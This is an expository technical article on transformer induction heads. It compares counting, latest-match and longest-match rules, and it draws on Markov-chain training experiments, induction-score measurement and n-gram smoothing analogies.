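# Do induction heads count or copy? Markov-chain models compared with language models

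## What an induction head does when a token has had several continuations

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token (a word or a fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier appearances of the current token and raises the probability of the tokens that came right after them. If a novel has mentioned the Dursleys a few times and the fragment "D" comes up again, an induction head makes "urs" more likely. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described such heads in December 2021, and in March 2022 they reported finding them in every transformer with more than one layer that they had examined.

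A common token rarely has the same successor every time, so an induction head often has several candidates for the next token. In small models that researchers trained on artificial random sequences, induction heads use all the earlier appearances of the token and in effect count how often each successor followed it. In large language models, they are usually described as copying what followed one earlier appearance, often the latest. Testing which account fits a given head requires sequences on which counting and copying give different predictions, but much of the standard evidence comes from sequences on which the two must agree.

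An *occurrence* is an earlier appearance of the current token in the context, and its *continuation* is the token right after it.

### The two-step circuit

At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from, and the match between query and key gives a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. With these weights the head averages the value vectors, which hold the content it reads from each position:

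$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = 1$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head adds a transformed version of this average to the model's internal state, where it can raise or lower the logits, the scores that a final softmax turns into probabilities. Because the weights from position $i$ sum to 1, the head delivers the content of a single position if that position gets all the weight, and a blend if the weight is split among, say, four positions.

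Induction needs two heads in different layers. The induction head should attend to a token B because A came before it, but the key at B initially holds information only about B. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how two-layer attention-only transformers solve this problem. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. The position of B therefore also holds information about A. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with this information about preceding tokens. When the current token is A, the query matches the key at every position that follows an A. The head reads the token at the matching position, here B, and raises its logit. If there is no match, the head attends to the first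 token of the text, an attention sink from which it reads almost nothing.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if its size (the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head fetches the position of a previous copy of the current token, and the induction head then moves that position forward by one.

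### Three rules

Suppose a model has to predict the next token in the sequence A B A B A B A C A. The last A has four earlier occurrences. B followed the first three, and C followed the fourth.

Under the *counting rule*, the head spreads its attention evenly over the four continuations, so B gets 3/4 and C gets 1/4. Under the *latest-match rule*, all the attention goes to the continuation of the most recent occurrence, so the head predicts C. The *longest-match rule* also chooses one occurrence, the one whose preceding tokens match the current ones for the longest stretch. It can't choose between the four occurrences in this sequence, because the last A follows a C and no earlier A does, so each occurrence matches for only one token. In the sequence D A B E A C D A, the rule predicts B, because the current A follows a D, as did the A that led to B.

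| Rule | A B A B A B A C A | D A B E A C D A |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | B 3/4, C 1/4 | B 1/2, C 1/2 |
| Latest match | C | C |
| Longest match | four-way tie | B |

In symbols, let $x_T$ be the current token and let $M$ be the set of positions $s$ with $x_{s-1} = x_T$, that is, the positions of the continuations. If the head gives weight $a_s$ to position $s$, then the share of its attention that favours token $v$ is

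$$p(v) = \sum_{s \in M,\; x_s = v} a_s$$

Counting sets $a_s = 1/|M|$ for every $s$ in $M$. The latest-match rule sets $a_s = 1$ for the largest $s$ in $M$. The longest-match rule sets $a_s = 1$ for the $s$ in $M$ with the greatest $\ell(s)$, where $\ell(s)$ is the number of tokens that match when reading backwards from $s-1$ and from $T$. The head adds to the logits, as does the rest of the model, so these shares are not the model's probabilities.

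A *counting head* follows the first rule, and a *copying head* puts nearly all its attention on one occurrence, however it chooses that occurrence. A real head may do neither. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on the four occurrences in the first sequence give B 0.4 and C 0.6, which is a count weighted towards recent occurrences. A head can also favour longer matches without ignoring shorter ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes heads in language models that give longer repeats more weight when the recent text has occurred before. When it has not, the same heads still favour some occurrence, based on content that comparing the preceding tokens would miss.

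In its minimal form, the induction circuit counts. The induction head compares the current token with the mark that the previous-token head left, and that mark holds the identity of only one token. Every position that follows an A therefore receives the same score, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so each continuation is weighted by how often it has followed A. To prefer one occurrence over another, the head needs something more to compare, such as position in the text or tokens further back. Elhage and colleagues had already found that in some two-layer models a first-layer head attends a little further back than the previous token, which would let an induction head match on more than one token.

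### The original descriptions and their paraphrases

The founding papers' verbal description of induction heads is less precise than the circuit itself. Elhage and colleagues write that the heads "search over the context for previous examples of the present token" and, on finding a match, "then look at the next token and copy it". This description does not explain how a head gets from several examples to a single continuation. The demonstrations did not require an explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the running illustration, the earlier instances of "D" at issue are each followed by "urs". A harder test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so a token in the third copy has two earlier occurrences with identical continuations.

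Olsson and colleagues vary in how they describe which earlier occurrence of a token an induction head uses. In their introduction, the head finds "the token that came after it last time", which most readers will take to mean the latest occurrence. A few paragraphs later, it finds "a previous place in the sequence" where the token occurred, which could be any of them, and later still they refer to "previous instances", in the plural. Their formal definition requires two properties on a repeated random sequence. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, and copying means that it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Copying in this sense describes the head's output. A counting head also has this property, because it raises the logit of every continuation it attends to, so the word "copying" in the 2022 definition is no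 evidence for a copying head in the narrower sense.

In a footnote to the same paper, Olsson and colleagues report that the simplest induction heads match one preceding token but that they "often observe" heads with a fuzzy match over several, which somewhat favours the longest-match rule. They also compare induction to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, with the earlier context as its data points, and argue that it should improve as the data points accumulate. But a nearest-neighbour method may either return the answer of the single closest case or average over several close ones, and both versions improve with more data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these an induction head does.

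In a replication that appeared alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention scores of an induction head in a two-layer model with an idealised rule under which the head attends to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the loss that the model incurred without the head. Adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%. One-token matching thus accounted for most of the head's effect in that small model, and about a quarter remained unexplained.

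Tom Lieberum examined larger public models, including GPT2-XL, which he gave a text containing the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice. In one head, virtually every token in the repeat attended to the token that had followed it in the original. The paragraph contains many commas, and a head that matched on the comma alone and counted would have spread its attention over all the tokens that had followed one. This head must therefore have used more than the current token. The observation comes from inspecting attention maps and is not quantified, but it is an early sign that heads in language models can be more selective than the minimal circuit.

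Later authors had to settle on some wording, and many settled on the latest match. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) defines the induction task, with a reference to the 2021 paper, as "completing the most recent bigram", a bigram being a pair of adjacent tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has the head predict the token that follows "the previous occurrence of A", as though there were only one. Sanford and colleagues made the rule exact. For the token $\sigma_i$ at position $i$, the correct output is

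$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j_i+1}, \qquad j_i = \max\{\,j < i : \sigma_j = \sigma_i\,\}$$

This appeals to theorists because it gives every position one right answer. But their lower bound for one-layer transformers does not depend on it. The proof uses an input whose final symbol appears exactly once earlier, so the same bound applies to a head that counts.

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, read the 2021 illustration the other way. They point out that "D" appears several times before the current position and that the head detects every occurrence. They criticise earlier formalisations, including work by Sanford and co-authors, for keeping only the most recent one. Their own formula gives position $s$ a weight proportional to $\exp(x_T^\top W^\ast x_{s-1})$, where the tokens are vectors and the matrix $W^\ast$ measures their similarity. Making $W^\ast$ larger takes attention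 away from weaker matches, but positions that follow the same token still get equal weight. Wang and colleagues also define a version that compares the last few tokens instead of one, so that "The D" can match "Mr D" and "Mrs D", and occurrences of "D" can differ in weight depending on the tokens before them.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) use both readings in a single paper, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They first describe the circuit of Elhage and colleagues as one that "looks for recent occurrence(s) of the current token" and promotes the tokens that followed. In their review of related work, they write that the same heads retrieve the token after "the most recent occurrence". They reserve the name *statistical induction head* for a head that uses all previous occurrences to compute the probability of the next token, as a counting head does.

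*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, is unusual in defining "most-recent induction" and "most-frequent induction" separately. It applies both to the sequence A C A B D A C D C A. At the final A, both output C, which followed the previous A and has followed A twice, while B has followed it once. They differ only at the last C, where A and D have each followed C once. The most-recent version outputs D, and the most-frequent version breaks the tie alphabetically and outputs A. The difference would be clearer at the end of A B A B A B A C A, where most-recent induction would output C and most-frequent induction would output B. Most-frequent induction still falls short of the counting rule, because it returns only the most frequent continuation and discards the proportions.

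### The induction score and its blind spot

In large models researchers seldom trace the circuit through the weights. They find induction heads with a score. The simplest version takes $N$ different random tokens and repeats the sequence once, so that the model reads $2N$ tokens. Each token in the second copy has its earlier occurrence exactly $N$ positions back and the continuation one position after that. The induction score is the average attention to this continuation:

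$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names, averaged the attention from each token to the token after its first occurrence. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) used a prompt made of two copies of the same token sequence, on which an ideal head scores 1. The tokens are random so that a head cannot score well by relying on which words usually go together.

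With two copies of a sequence, each token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence and therefore one continuation to attend to. Counting, latest-match and longest-match heads all score 1 in this case. A high score shows that a head performs induction, but does not show how it would treat a second, conflicting continuation.

More copies could in principle help distinguish the rules, and Olsson and colleagues did use more. They repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times after a start token and averaged over 10 such examples. A token in the fourth copy therefore has three earlier occurrences. But their score averages all attention entries that lead back to the matching places in earlier copies, which hides how the attention is divided among those places. The last three copies have earlier matches, which makes 75 positions and 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 150 entries. At each position, an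 ideal counting head spreads one unit of attention over the matching entries, while an ideal copying head puts the whole unit on one of them. The entries add up to 75 in both cases, so both heads score 0.5.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied the score to Meta's 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. For each token after the first copy, its pseudo-code adds up the attention to the continuation in every earlier copy. It then divides the total for all these tokens by the number of tokens, which is $3L$ for a sequence of length $L$. Both ideal heads score 1. They would score 1/2 if the total were divided by the number of attention entries added, as the 2022 wording literally suggests.

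A score that added up only the attention to the *latest* continuation could better distinguish these heads, using the same attention maps. A latest-match head would still get 1, while a counting head would get 1 in the second copy, 1/2 in the third and 1/3 in the fourth, an average of about 0.61. This score would not separate a latest-match head from a longest-match head, because in a sequence that repeats as a block, the most recent occurrence always has the longest matching stretch behind it. The match runs back through one more whole copy than for the occurrence before it.

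The pooled score remains in use, sometimes under other names. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls it the next-token matching score, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes it with 50 random tokens repeated four times. At least one restatement has changed the measure. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes it as attention from the second A back to the first A. An ideal induction head would score close to zero on that measure, because it attends to the B that follows the first A. The original text may have encouraged such slips. In September 2022 Olsson and colleagues changed "preceded" to "followed" in their definition, and the new version, read literally, points to the token *before* the earlier occurrence. The intended meaning is clear only from the next sentence, which refers to the token that induction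 would suggest comes next.

Block repetition also cannot distinguish the rules by what a head promotes, however attention is added up. Every earlier occurrence of a token is followed by the same token, so every rule makes the same prediction. Distinguishing the rules requires sequences in which the same token has had different successors, and random Markov chains can generate any number of these.

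## A two-layer transformer trained on random Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. Its transition matrix $P$ has one row for each possible current token, and the entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$. Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on such chains and drew a new matrix for every sequence, so a model can estimate a sequence's transition probabilities only from the sequence itself.

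They drew each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every set of $k$ probabilities that sum to 1 is equally likely. With two tokens, this means picking the probability of one successor uniformly between 0 and 1. Most experiments used two or three different tokens and sequences of length 100. The models had two attention layers with one head each, vectors of 16 numbers, and no feed-forward networks (MLPs), which normally come after attention. A training run took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

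In a blog post about the work, Edelman and colleagues ask what should come next in a sequence of fifteen tokens that begins 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 and ends in 2, with no other 2 in between. One method gives each of the three possible tokens a probability of 1/3. Another goes by how common each token is, which favours 1 because it makes up nine of the fifteen. A third looks at what followed the two earlier 2s, and gives 0 and 1 equal probability because each followed once. The chain produced 0, while the latest-match rule would have chosen 1.

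Each token is drawn at random, so even a predictor that has the true matrix cannot be sure of the next one, and a single draw is weak evidence of how well a model predicts. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared the model's probabilities with the true ones. They used the KL divergence, which is the model's average extra log loss relative to a predictor that has the true matrix.

### The best possible prediction

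Suppose the current token $i$ has $N_i$ earlier occurrences, and $c_{ij}$ of them have the continuation $j$. If the row of the matrix for $i$ is $(p_1, \dots, p_k)$, these continuations had the probability

$$p_1^{c_{i1}}\, p_2^{c_{i2}} \cdots p_k^{c_{ik}}$$

Before the sequence began, all rows were equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a row given the sequence is therefore proportional to this product. The prediction with the lowest expected log loss is the average of $p_j$ over that density. With two tokens, $c$ continuations of one kind and $N$ in total, the average is

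$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,c+1}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,c}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp} = \frac{c+1}{N+2}$$

The same calculation for $k$ tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{ij} \mid x] = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The 1 in the numerator is a pseudo-count, a constant added to every count so that unseen continuations keep some probability. Statisticians call this Laplace smoothing. For a Dirichlet distribution with other parameters $\alpha_j$, the 1 becomes $\alpha_j$ and $k$ becomes the sum of the parameters.

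In the sequence A B A B A B A C A, with three possible tokens, A has been followed by B three times, by C once and by A never. The best prediction for the next token is therefore 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A, while the raw fractions are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If A had not occurred before the final position, each token would get 1/3. If B had followed A 300 times and C 100 times, B would get 301/403, or about 0.747, so the pseudo-counts would barely change the raw fraction of 0.75.

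The formula ignores the little information that the first token of each sequence carries about the matrix, because Edelman and colleagues drew that token from the chain's long-run frequencies. The resulting error becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

The formula also gives the extra loss from copying. With two tokens, a predictor that uses only the latest continuation does best by giving it a probability of 2/3, the formula's value after a single observation. Averaged over all rows, its loss is then 0.137 nats (units of natural-log loss) higher than that of a predictor with the true matrix. If the predictor always answers 1/2, its loss is 0.193 nats higher, so using the latest continuation removes less than a third of the avoidable loss. With counting, the gap is about 0.039 nats after ten occurrences of the current token and 0.009 after fifty.

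### The counting circuit, matrix by matrix

Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with one head per layer can compute the fractions $c_{ij}/N_i$, by writing down weights that do it. Each position has a vector with three slots of $k$ numbers. The first slot holds the position's own token as a one-hot vector $e_x$, which has a 1 in the place of token $x$ and 0 elsewhere. The other two slots start empty. If $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$, written as a row, then the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

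$$\frac{(z_i W_Q)\,(z_j W_K + v_{i-j+1})^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d = 3k$ and the vector $v$ depends only on the distance between the two positions.

The first layer has to build a previous-token head. Its matrices are

$$W_Q^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} cI & 0 & 0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^{(1)} = 0, \quad W_V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with $c$ a large number. Because $W_K^{(1)}$ is zero, the tokens at earlier positions have no influence on the scores. Only distance counts. The vector $v$ has ones in its first slot for the position one step back and zeros for every other distance. The query $W_Q^{(1)}$ produces is $c$ times a one-hot vector, so the score is $c/\sqrt{d}$ for the previous position and 0 for all others, and with a large $c$ the softmax puts almost all the weight there. $W_V^{(1)}$ moves the token it finds from the first slot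 to the second. After this layer, position $i$ holds $(e_{x_i},\, e_{x_{i-1}},\, 0)$.

The second layer uses

$$W_Q^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} cI & 0 & 0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ I & 0 & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & I\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and no information about distance. The query is again the current token. $W_K^{(2)}$ takes the key from the second slot, where each position stores its predecessor. The score is therefore $c/\sqrt{d}$ wherever $x_{j-1} = x_i$, and 0 elsewhere. All matching positions have the same score, so each gets a weight of about $1/N_i$. $W_V^{(2)}$ copies the tokens at those positions into the third slot, which ends up holding

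$$\sum_{j:\,x_{j-1}=x_i} \frac{1}{N_i}\, e_{x_j} = \left(\frac{c_{i1}}{N_i}, \dots, \frac{c_{ik}}{N_i}\right)$$

A final matrix reads out this slot. For the last A in A B A B A B A C A, the second layer works as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | C | A |
| Predecessor | none | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | C |
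| Weight | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first column is slightly idealized. Position 1 has no predecessor, but attention weights must sum to 1, so the previous-token head there attends to position 1 itself. The weights therefore record A as its own predecessor, and the actual result is B 3/5, C 1/5 and A 1/5. Adding a start token removes this error, and in a long sequence the error makes little difference anyway. The circuit also departs from the best prediction when the current token is new. No position matches, so all scores are 0 and the head averages over the whole sequence, which gives the frequencies of single tokens instead of $1/k$ for each.

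### What trained models do

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Edelman and colleagues looked at a trained model's attention on a fifteen-token sequence that contains five 2s, one of them at the end. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer, the final 2 attended to the token after each of the four earlier 2s (1, 2, 0 and 1). A latest-match head would have attended only to the last of these tokens.

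Such maps show which positions get attention, but they are poor evidence of whether the weights are equal. The loss is better evidence. The trained models came close to the loss of the best possible predictor, after a long plateau at which they predicted from single-token frequencies. With two tokens and 100 positions, a token has about 50 earlier occurrences on average, so the best predictor's gap is around 0.01 nats. A head that used only the latest continuation could not get its gap below 0.137 nats. A mild preference for recent occurrences would raise the loss much less, so a low loss does not exclude it.

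Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages. Models with MLPs behaved much the same, as did models with a vocabulary of eight tokens. For the latter, Edelman and colleagues doubled the sequence length to 200 because a larger matrix takes more data to estimate. They also trained models only on doubly stochastic matrices, in which the columns as well as the rows sum to 1 and every token is equally common in the long run. These models still predicted well on unrestricted matrices, as expected if the circuit counts transitions regardless of the matrix.

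One-layer models never did notably better than predicting from single-token frequencies, even though Edelman and colleagues trained them for about eight times as long, on roughly a million sequences. Adding MLPs or changing how the model encodes position did not help. Sanford and colleagues proved a lower bound that is consistent with these results.

When the next token depended on the two tokens before it, models with one head in the first layer stalled at the loss of a predictor that matches only one token. Models with more first-layer heads came close to the best possible loss. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token before that. The second layer can then find earlier occurrences of the pair and count the tokens that followed. Extra heads make this easier to learn but are not necessary, since Edelman and colleagues cite later work in which one head per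 layer sufficed after long enough training. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent the counting rule for any number of preceding tokens.

### From fractions to probabilities

The circuit's output differs from the best prediction in two ways. First, it loses information about the counts, because attention returns fractions, and 3 continuations out of 4 give the same fraction as 300 out of 400. With three possible tokens, the best prediction for B is 0.571 in the first case and 0.747 in the second, but the head's output doesn't distinguish them. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a general version of this for attention that has neither position information nor a causal mask. Such a model gives "10" and "1100" the same representation because it preserves only the ratio of the digits.

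Other parts of a model can recover the number of matches. If a head attends equally to $n$ matching tokens, each gets a weight of $1/n$, and *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a circuit that extracts and inverts this weight, using an MLP whose size grows with the largest count. A simpler solution is to add a token at the start of the sequence that always receives some attention, so that its share shrinks as the number of matches grows. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), a model with such a token reported how often each letter occurred in a short sequence with 99.9% accuracy. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the token can also supply an induction head with pseudo-counts. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, doesn't need this token. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a result that a single Mamba layer can implement Laplace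 smoothing on Markov chains.

Removing the softmax from attention does not solve the problem. Edelman and colleagues analyzed a simplified model whose second layer adds up the matches without dividing by their number, so its logits are proportional to counts. If each match adds 0.5 to a logit, then three matches followed by B and one followed by C give odds of $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1, in favor of B. With 300 and 100 matches, the odds are $e^{100}$ to 1, when they should be about 3 to 1.

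The other discrepancy concerns the scale of the output. The fractions enter the model's output as logits, and the final softmax exponentiates them. It would return the fractions unchanged if it received their logarithms. Suppose the model multiplies the fractions by a scale $s$. After A B A B A B A C A, the logits are $\tfrac34 s$ for B, $\tfrac14 s$ for C and 0 for A, and the odds of B over C are

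$$\frac{e^{3s/4}}{e^{s/4}} = e^{s/2}$$

| | B | C | A | Odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 3 to 1 |
| Best prediction | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 2 to 1 |
| Head with $s = 1$ | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Head with $s = 2.2$ | 0.656 | 0.218 | 0.126 | 3 to 1 |
| Head with $s = 10$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | 148 to 1 |

The last three rows have the same attention and differ only in scale. With $s = 10$, the output looks like a copy of B even though the head has counted accurately.

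Edelman and colleagues address the problem in a footnote. They approximate the logarithm of each fraction $x$ by $ax + b$, and report that this can come close to the best possible loss. The constant $b$ raises every logit equally and cancels in the softmax, so only the scale $a$ affects the prediction. A straight line fits a logarithm badly near zero, but this matters little here because rows drawn from a flat distribution are seldom extreme. With two tokens and a very long sequence, the best scale is about 2.6, and the approximation adds only 0.005 nats to the loss on average. The error is larger for extreme rows. With a scale of 2.2, for example, a continuation that makes up 99% of the occurrences gets odds of less than 9 to 1.

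A language model has a far larger vocabulary, which pushes the scale up. Suppose an induction head, without help from other components, had to give B the same probability as 50,000 other tokens combined, each with a logit of 0. It would need $e^{3s/4} = 50{,}000$, or $s \approx 14.4$, and the odds of B over C would then exceed 1,300 to 1. Other components do suppress unsuitable tokens, so the real scale may be lower. Even so, near-certainty in a model's output is weak evidence for a copying head. Which token the model ranks first is more informative, since counting favours B in this sequence and the latest-match rule favours C.

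An MLP after the attention can do the conversion properly because it can compute nonlinear functions. Some theoretical work avoids the conversion. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer model learns a generalised induction head when trained on chains in which a token may depend on several earlier ones. Their model's final average is already a probability distribution, and the loss takes its logarithm directly, after adding a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for continuations that have not occurred.

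### Why this task requires counting

The best prediction depends only on how often each token has followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The order of these continuations doesn't matter, because the transition matrix stays the same throughout a sequence and an occurrence 90 tokens back is as good a sample as the latest one. Favouring recent occurrences would therefore waste data. Favouring longer matches would too, because the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. Most rows of the matrix leave real uncertainty about the next token, so a single continuation is a poor estimate of a row's probabilities.

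The number of different matrices used in training also matters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models with MLPs on a fixed set of chains over ten tokens and varied the size of the set. With few chains, the models memorised the matrices. They used the sequence to identify which chain had produced it and then retrieved the stored probabilities, which takes less context than estimating them afresh. Their second layer spread its attention broadly and did not single out the continuations of the current token. With many chains, counting heads formed, and the models also predicted well on chains outside the set. With an intermediate number, the models counted at first and switched to memorised matrices later in training. Training on Markov chains therefore produces a counting head only if the chains are too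 varied to memorise.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar task in which counting is unnecessary. Its sequences imitate Shakespeare one character at a time. Most characters follow transition probabilities that are the same in every sequence, but a few trigger characters are each followed by the same character every time they appear in a sequence. That successor changes from one sequence to the next. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

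In this task, all earlier occurrences of a trigger have the same continuation, so counting, latest-match and longest-match heads make the same prediction, as they do on the repeated random sequences used to compute the induction score. High accuracy therefore cannot show which rule a head follows. The weights that Bietti and colleagues give as a solution describe a counting head. Their second-layer matrix gives the same score to every position that comes after the trigger, so the head averages over all of them, although any one of them would be enough.

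When the triggers vary, the trained head also responds to ordinary repeated characters, which can be followed by different characters each time. Counting and copying can then give different predictions, but the correct prediction depends on the fixed transition probabilities, not the context. Bietti and colleagues found that the model often predicted the retrieved character when it was an unlikely successor under those probabilities, which is a reasonable sign that the character before it was a trigger.

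Their training runs also show that the task requires little of the context. The previous-token head became accurate at early positions, up to about the 64th of 256, much sooner than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because a trigger usually first appears early, and that first appearance is enough to predict what follows every later one. On the chains of Edelman and colleagues, a model that used only a state's first occurrence would do no better than one that used only its latest.

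## How one attention rule can count, copy or do something in between

The counting circuit that Edelman and colleagues wrote down is exact only in the limit where its constant $c$ is so large that positions without a match get no weight. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Francesco D'Angelo, Oğuz Kaan Yüksel and two colleagues worked out what the circuit computes when $c$ is moderate and the head compares several tokens instead of one. Partial matches then also contribute, and the strength of the matching determines whether one long match outweighs several short ones.

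### Weights that grow with the match

Suppose the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, which form the current context. The first layer has $k$ heads, and head $r$ copies the token from $r$ steps back. Each position $s$ then holds its own token and the $k$ tokens before it. The second layer has one head, which compares those $k$ tokens with the current context, place by place. An agreement in place $r$ adds $b_r$ to the attention score. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, position $s$ gets a weight proportional to

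$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} b_r\,[x_{s-r} = x_{T+1-r}]\Big)$$

where $T$ is the current position and the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. If every $b_r$ equals $b$, each further agreement multiplies the weight by $e^b$. A position with no agreement has weight 1, not 0.

The head averages the tokens at all these positions. The model's probability for token $v$ is

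$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s=v} w_s}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{s} w_s}$$

The sums run over every position that has $k$ tokens before it, up to and including the current position. $|V|$ is the number of different tokens, and $e^\kappa$ is the weight of a special token at the beginning of the sequence. In a model without that token, both terms with $\kappa$ drop out. The formula gives probabilities directly, which avoids the problem of turning fractions into logits.

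At $b = 0$ every position has the same weight, so the head predicts each token with probability equal to its frequency. As $b$ grows, attention concentrates on the positions that agree in all $k$ places, and the head counts what followed the full context. If the full context has occurred ten times, its ten continuations get equal attention however large $b$ is, so strong matching alone doesn't make the head copy. The head copies only when a single position matches better than all the others.

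The rule also differs from the longest-match rule, which reads backwards and stops at the first disagreement. D'Angelo and colleagues' head adds up agreements wherever they occur. If the strengths are equal, a position that agrees only on the token two steps back gets as much weight as one that agrees only on the last token, even though the first position does not follow an earlier occurrence of the current token.

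### One long match against three short ones

In the sequence D A C E A B E A B E A B D A, with $k = 2$, the current context is D A, which has occurred once before and was followed by C. The other three earlier As each came after E and were followed by B. Counting the continuations of A gives B a probability of 3/4. The latest-match rule also predicts B, but the longest-match rule predicts C.

C agrees in both places and has weight $e^{2b}$. Each B agrees in one place and has weight $e^b$, so the odds of C over B are

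$$\frac{e^{2b}}{3e^{b}} = \frac{e^b}{3}$$

Eight other positions match in neither place. They hold the tokens A, D and E, and each has weight 1. They lower the probabilities of both B and C without changing the odds of C over B.

| Strength $b$ | Odds of C over B | C | B | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | even | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 6.7 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
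| 5 | 49 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

The non-matching positions matter more in a larger vocabulary. With five equally common tokens in random order, about 1 position in 25 agrees in both places and 16 in 25 agree in neither. Full matches outweigh the non-matching positions only if $e^{2b}$ exceeds 16, which requires $b$ above 1.4. A longer sequence doesn't change this, because both groups grow at the same rate.

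### Smoothing with shorter matches

Language models built on word counts had the same problem decades ago. A model that counts word pairs gives zero probability to any pair missing from its training text. Laplace smoothing removes the zeros by adding a constant to every count, but it treats all missing pairs alike. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman point out that "burnish the" and "burnish thou" get the same probability if neither has occurred, although "the" is far more common than "thou". Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer had proposed a remedy in 1980 that mixes the estimate from word pairs with the estimate from single words. When Chen and Goodman compared the methods on news text and on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English prose, adding a constant performed poorly. Jelinek and Mercer's mixture did consistently well if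 its weights were tuned on held-out text.

The attention rule is also a mixture of this kind. To see why, write $e^b$ as $1 + \gamma$. A position that agrees in both places then has weight

$$(1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2$$

A position that matches on both the last token and the token before it has weight $1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2$. Every position gets the 1, each single-token match adds $\gamma$, and matching the pair adds $\gamma^2$. The weights of all twelve positions in the example add up to $12 + 5\gamma + \gamma^2$. At $b = 3$, the mixture is 77% two-token estimate, 20% one-token estimates and 3% plain token frequencies.

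Jelinek and Mercer's method sets these shares in advance, whereas in the attention rule they depend on the sequence. If D A had never occurred before, the $\gamma^2$ term would be zero and the shorter matches would determine the prediction. Slava Katz's 1987 back-off method does this with an explicit rule, trying the longest context first and moving to the next shorter one until it finds one with a nonzero count. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the attention rule as a soft version of back-off that also uses matches with gaps in them.

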